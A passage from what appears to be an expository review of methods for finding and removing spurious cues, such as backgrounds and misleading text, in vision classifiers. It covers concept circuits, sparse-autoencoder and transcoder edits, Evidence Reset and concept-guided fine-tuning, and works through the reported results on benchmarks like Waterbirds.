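This design leaves the background out of the circuit. The lake is the same in both pictures, so a connection that carries only information about the lake has $r_u(x) \approx r_u(\tilde{x})$. Switching it from one version to the other has almost no effect, so the method drops it, however much the model relies on the lake. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits for recognising the object. But the connections outside the circuit still carry the background from the edited picture,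 so the high accuracy may partly depend on it. A sparse circuit for "waterbird" is therefore not evidence that the model would recognise the bird without the lake.

An auditor could reverse the design by keeping the bird and editing the background, and the remaining connections would be those that carry the cue. Żukowska and colleagues did something similar with text, pairing pictures that had a misleading word written on them with the same pictures without it, and found circuits for 13 such words in CLIP. Weakening the signals along these circuits made the words much less effective at misleading the model, which supports the claim that the circuits carry the cue. However, the method required knowing the cue beforehand.

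Even for one class, the method doesn't always find the same circuit. Two runs on different pictures of a class produced circuits that shared 60% to 80% of all the connections found in either (a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8). Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, since several overlapping circuits can do the same job. If so, a connection that carries information about a watermark might be missing from one circuit only because another route was enough, and an auditor would need several runs before treating its absence as reassuring.

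## Checking and removing a suspected cue by editing the model

A saliency map or a concept circuit can suggest that a model relies on a cue, and editing the model tests whether it does. A heatmap that is bright on trees, for example, doesn't show what the model would predict without them. To find out, the researcher suppresses the model's representation of the cue, runs the remaining layers as usual and records which predictions change. If trees led the model to classify a waterbird as a landbird, suppressing "tree" should correct that error and others like it, and predictions for pictures without trees should stay the same, but either expectation can turn out wrong.

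Suppressing any active concept disturbs the model a little, so a fair test also suppresses randomly chosen concepts and compares the results. An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. Removing attention heads from the X-ray classifiers had no selective effect, either because the classifiers did not use the hospital label or because other parts of the network still carried it.

An edit also acts on an internal feature whose name may be wrong. If the feature called "tree" responds partly to the way landbirds perch, suppressing it removes some of the bird too. Researchers can guard against this by changing the background of the picture both with and without the edit. With $\Delta_q$ for the model's reliance on the background before the edit and $\Delta_q^{\text{edit}}$ for its reliance afterwards, the edit has removed a share of

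$$1 - \frac{\Delta_q^{\text{edit}}}{\Delta_q}.$$

If the lake contributes 4.0 to the logit before the edit and 1.0 after it, the edit has removed 75% of the model's reliance on the lake. Most studies instead report a gain in accuracy, which is weaker evidence that the edit reduced this reliance.

### Turning "tree" and "rock" down and up

In the ViSAE example of a waterbird mistaken for a landbird, the four most active concepts were "bird" at 7.09, "water" at 3.90, "tree" at 2.53 and "rock" at 2.46. Li and colleagues left the first two alone and changed the other two in both directions:

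| "Tree" and "rock" | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (2.53 and 2.46) | Landbird | 54% |
| Both set to 0 | Waterbird | 89% |
| Both raised to 5.00 | Landbird | 94% |

The third row makes the second more convincing. Almost any disturbance might flip an answer held with only 54% confidence, but a random one would be unlikely to make the model strongly confident in one answer when the two concepts are reduced and in the opposite answer when they are increased.

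The two effects are also similar in size. Removing 4.99 units of land concepts shifted the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities) by 2.25 towards "waterbird", and adding 5.01 units shifted them by 2.59 towards "landbird". That is 0.45 and 0.52 per unit, so for this picture the model's answer changes roughly in proportion to how much of the two concepts is removed or added.

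This is only one picture, and it is odd that the "water" feature is active when the bird is on land. The feature may respond to the waterbird itself or to something in the scenery that resembles water. In the second case, the edit removed one background cue but left another that favoured the right answer. Pasting a landbird onto the same scene and repeating the edit would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then classified the landbird as a waterbird, it would be relying more on the remaining "water" feature than on the bird.

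### What landbirds on water would add

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* measures the effect of edits on whole groups of pictures. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of CLIP's ViT-B/32. They traced one concept circuit for training pictures with water backgrounds and another for those with land backgrounds. They assumed that concepts in both circuits describe the bird, and set every concept found in only one circuit to its average activation.

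The table compares this edit with several others. SpLiCE, an earlier method, edits only CLIP's final representation, and a person chooses which concepts to remove, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The two SAEs had the same dictionary size and sparsity as the transcoder, and the researchers used the same rule as for the transcoder to choose which concepts to remove. The random edit removed the same number of concepts, drawn from the highly active ones.

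| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The transcoder edit raised the model's score on waterbirds by 23 points and lowered its score on landbirds by three. Random removal made the model worse at recognising waterbirds, so the gain isn't a general effect of disturbing the model.

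However, both columns show birds on land, so we can't tell from them what the edit did. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for "waterbird" and predicts "waterbird" when the total is positive. A waterbird contributes 1, a landbird −1, a water background 1.5 and a land background −1.5. One possible edit removes the background's contribution, while another keeps it and adds 1 to the total for every picture.

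| Picture | Unedited total | Background removed | 1 added to every total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | −0.5 (wrong) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Landbird on land | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Landbird on water | 0.5 (wrong) | −1.0 | 1.5 (wrong) |

Both edits correct the prediction for the waterbird on land and leave the landbird on land correctly classified. The first also corrects the landbird on water, but the second makes that error worse because it only shifts predictions towards the waterbird class.

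The published accuracies fit either explanation, that the edit removed the background's influence or that it only made the classifier favour "waterbird". If the classifier's scores for the two kinds of bird on land follow normal curves of equal width, moving the cut-off until 71% of the waterbirds are classified correctly would leave about 93% of the landbirds correct, compared with the measured 95%. Accuracy on landbirds on water should rise if the edit removed the background's influence and fall if it only favoured "waterbird". Gandelsman and colleagues did report accuracy for this group when they removed CLIP's location heads, and it rose.

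The rule for choosing concepts may also remove concepts that describe the bird. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the pictures with water show waterbirds, and 98% of those with land show landbirds, so a concept such as "webbed feet" could appear only in the water circuit. The rule would then remove it as background. Tracing each circuit on equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds would reduce this risk. The rule also needs a background label for each picture, so it can run automatically only after someone suspects the background.

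### Why the reported gains range from 2 to 48 points

Li and colleagues report a much larger gain from editing SAE concepts with ViSAE, which improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 48.2%, 23.8% better than existing methods. These are probably percentage points, because three of the same researchers describe the lead of 0.71 over 0.60 as 11.0% in the transcoder paper. If so, the accuracy before the edit was at most 51.8%, which is consistent with the transcoder paper's 0.48.

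Yet the ordinary SAE in the transcoder paper gained only five points on the same group, waterbirds on land. The two results are compatible because that SAE was a baseline built to match the transcoder. ViSAE's SAEs were trained on images chosen to cover many concepts, and each feature has a name, so a researcher can remove the "tree" and "rock" features and keep the rest.

The choice of concepts probably matters as much as the quality of the features. The transcoder paper's rule removes both water-specific and land-specific concepts, while in the ViSAE example "water" stayed active and presumably supported the correct answer. Removing only land concepts pushes predictions for birds on land towards "waterbird". This raises accuracy on waterbirds on land, but it might also make the model misclassify some landbirds on land. Setting a concept to zero can also be a stronger edit than setting it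 to its average, which leaves some of the concept in place.

A third study shows how much the result depends on such choices. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) edited the same CLIP model as the transcoder paper, but without training a classifier on top. Without that classifier, CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 22.4%. The researchers looked for SAE features that were more active, on average, with one kind of background than with the other, and set them to zero in one layer at a time.

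Removing features at the best layer raised worst-group accuracy by 2 points, to 24.6%, and at seven of the 12 layers worst-group accuracy didn't change at all. Joseph and colleagues chose how many features to remove using a strict rule that optimized both overall and worst-group accuracy, which partly explains these results. When they accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points, to 36.6%.

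Their edit against misleading text was more selective. They set 495 of the 49,152 dictionary features in the last layer, about 1%, to zero. On three sets of pictures with misleading words on them, accuracy rose from 54% to 79%, from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, it fell by only 0.7 points. Accuracy changed much more where the cue was present than elsewhere, as one would expect if the edit had removed mainly the cue.

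The best layer also depended on the cue. For backgrounds, it was layer 2 under the strict rule and layer 5 under the looser one. For blond hair in portraits, the best layers were 7 to 9. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue such as a background is easier to isolate in early layers because it mixes with other features as it passes through the network.

### Evidence Reset

Wang and Lu choose the layer separately for each picture. Their method, Evidence Reset, changes only the tokens at the cue's position, so it has to act before lock-in, while those tokens still control most of the cue's effect. For each training picture, it scores the layers before lock-in by

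$$\rho_\ell = (1 - L_\ell)\,W_\ell,$$

where $L_\ell$ is locality and $W_\ell$ is withdrawability. The score is high when the cue has begun to spread but its own tokens still control the prediction. If both values are 0.90 at layer 3, and layer 6 has a locality of 0.50 and a withdrawability of 0.40, the scores are 0.09 and 0.20. Layer 6 is then the better target.

A small network learns to use the image and a mask marking the cue to predict which layer to edit, if any. A second network hides the tokens under the mask and uses the surrounding tokens to reconstruct what the hidden ones would contain without the cue. The remaining layers then run on the result, and the classifier's weights don't change.

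Wang and Lu compare this with GroupDRO, a training method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO on Waterbirds. The table gives averages over a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% | 96.8% | 47.7% |
| GroupDRO | 91.0% | 95.0% | 68.9% |
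| Cue removed from the image | 85.7% | 94.1% | 63.8% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 96.0% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 96.3% | 77.3% |

Evidence Reset raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds by 18 points and lowered average accuracy by only half a point. Most of the gain doesn't depend on choosing a layer for each picture, since resetting every picture at the best fixed layer raised worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points.

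The average over two architectures may exaggerate the benefit for vision transformers. Ghosal and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% for a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds. If Wang and Lu's transformer also started at 89.3%, their ResNet-50 must have started at about 62%, close to the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues found for that network. The transformer could then have gained at most 11 points. But Wang and Lu's ViT-B/16 may have started lower, because worst-group accuracy depends heavily on pre-training.

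They also measured how far the corrected prediction remained from the prediction for the cue-free picture, as a share of the original distance. This is more informative than accuracy because it would expose an edit that merely favoured one class. Evidence Reset scored 0.14, compared with 0.64 for GroupDRO and 0.36 for removing the cue from the image. The scale doesn't quite match their definition, though, because an unedited model should score exactly 1 and they report 0.89 for ordinary fine-tuning on Waterbirds.

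Evidence Reset is hard to use in practice because it needs a mask for every test picture and, for training, pairs of pictures with and without the cue. In Waterbirds, both can be made from the outline of each bird. Elsewhere, users can provide them only if they already know what the cue is and where it lies. The method also can't handle a colour tint or traces of compression, because these cover the whole image, and masking all of it leaves no tokens from which to reconstruct the hidden ones.

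### Deleting patches that nobody has labelled

Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, try to find the patches without labels for the cue. They fine-tune a ViT-B/16, average the final patch tokens of each held-out image, and sort the images into two clusters. From each cluster they take the 20 most typical images and look for the patches whose key vectors in the last attention layer differ most from those of patches in the other cluster.

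A vision-language model describes these patches, and a language model summarises the descriptions. A person can then decide which cluster reflects a shortcut. In the experiments, an automatic rule made this choice, favouring a cluster in which one class dominates and the classifier is confidently right about that class but confidently wrong about the other.

For each new image, the method deletes the tokens of patches that resemble the suspicious ones. Finally, the researchers retrain the last layer on images without those patches. They tested this on three tasks with two classes each:

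| Task and cue | Unedited | Patches deleted | Last layer also retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, coloured bandage | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Knee X-rays, hospital tag | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Cartons, Chinese characters | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

These are worst-group accuracies. The worst groups contain pictures to which the researchers added the cue, for example by pasting bandages onto malignant lesions. Average accuracy also rose on all three tasks, by 2.5 to 4.5 points.

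The middle column gives the clearest evidence of reliance on the cue, because the classifier's weights are unchanged. On the knee X-rays, deleting patches produced nearly all of the gain. The deletion removed at least one patch from every X-ray with a tag and none from those without. For the skin lesions, it removed patches from 90% of pictures with a bandage and 5% of those without.

Retraining the last layer accounts for more than half of the gain on the other two tasks. This part of the gain is harder to interpret because the new layer may have learned to use the lesion instead of the bandage, or it may only have shifted the balance between the classes. Measuring accuracy on each of the four combinations of class and cue would help distinguish these explanations, as it would for the transcoder edit.

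Kuhn and colleagues also asked 50 people to pick out the shortcut from the language models' descriptions, without seeing any pictures. The participants were right 91% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. This shows that people can understand the descriptions. However, the researchers had first checked that the right answer was among the options, and an auditor with an unfamiliar dataset can't be sure that it is.

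The method suits cues that fill a few patches and separate the images into two groups. On celebrity portraits, where the expected cue was gender, it picked out the colour of clothes, jewellery and neckties instead. Kuhn and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that removing one spurious cue can make a classifier rely more on another. A classifier that becomes more accurate on pictures with bandages may therefore have started relying on another cue, such as a ruler beside the lesion. Kuhn and colleagues left Waterbirds out of their main tests because their ViT-B/16 already had a worst-group accuracy above 90% on it.

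### Training a model to produce a better map

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) changes the model's weights so that its saliency maps match chosen regions. The language model GPT-4o-mini lists visible concepts for each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird. A segmentation model finds these concepts in each training picture, and the regions it finds are combined into a mask $S$.

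The researchers compute each map with AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and write $\Phi_p$ for the score of patch $p$, between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{\lambda_1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \in \bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p),$$

where $\bar S$ contains the patches outside the mask. The first term penalises low scores inside the mask, and the second penalises high scores outside it. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1.2$, the second term has more weight. A separate classification term rewards confidence in the class that the model already predicts, which helps to preserve accuracy.

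Fine-tuning used only 1,500 ImageNet pictures, three from each of 500 classes. Elisha and colleagues also tried masks of the whole object in place of concept masks. These are the accuracies of a ViT-B:

| Test images | Original | Object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Rotated objects | 39.2% | 46.3% | 46.8% |

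ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ImageNet models tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of everyday objects. Accuracy also rose for classes that the fine-tuning pictures didn't include. Averaged over four models, the gain on ImageNet-A was 8.0 points for these classes and 7.3 points for the classes in the pictures. The exact figures are uncertain, because the fine-tuned ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A varies between 24.1% and 27.8% across the paper's tables.

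Most of the benefit seems to come from lowering the scores outside the mask. Removing the term that does this reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the term that raises the scores inside the mask left it unchanged. This fits the idea that the original model relied too much on backgrounds. It also suggests that highlighting beaks and wings matters less than the method's name implies, although the concept masks still determine what counts as outside.

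The maps' overlap with the outlines of objects also rose, from 62.9% to 68.2% for the ViT-B. But training had pushed the maps towards similar regions, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the model relies less on the background. Maps can also look better when the classifier has become worse. When the researchers left out the classification term, the maps came to resemble the outlines closely, but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 79.8%, below that of the original model.

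Training can lower a cue's saliency score without making the model rely on the cue any less. Suppose the logit is $z = w$, where $w$ is the amount of water, and an image has $w = 4$. Input × gradient gives the water a score of 4. If training changes the function to $z = 4\min(w, 1)$, the gradient at $w = 4$ is zero, so the score is also zero, but removing the water still lowers the logit by 4.

Layer-wise relevance propagation would detect this particular change, but training against a map has failed in practice too. In the skin-lesion experiment by Hesse and colleagues, such training nearly removed the coloured patch from the "benign" map, but the network still relied on the patch.

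Elisha and colleagues chose AttnLRP because its scores should add up to the model's output, but Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues found that most of the total was missing. Better accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show that the maps are faithful, because training with Grad-CAM maps also improved accuracy, reaching 25.9% on ImageNet-A compared with 27.8% for AttnLRP.

The accuracy gains are better evidence of a real improvement than the maps, since the model never trained on those test sets. But the gains don't identify the cause, because ObjectNet changes several things besides the background, and accuracy on rotated objects rose by almost eight points. Fine-tuning with masks taken from unrelated pictures would show how much of the gain depends on the right regions. Swapping backgrounds before and after fine-tuning would directly measure the change in the model's reliance on the background.

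Concept masks can also include the cue itself. Elisha and colleagues allow masks to include useful context, such as water for recognising a duck. If a mask for "waterbird" included the lake, fine-tuning would teach the model to rely on the lake, and the resulting saliency map would match the mask.
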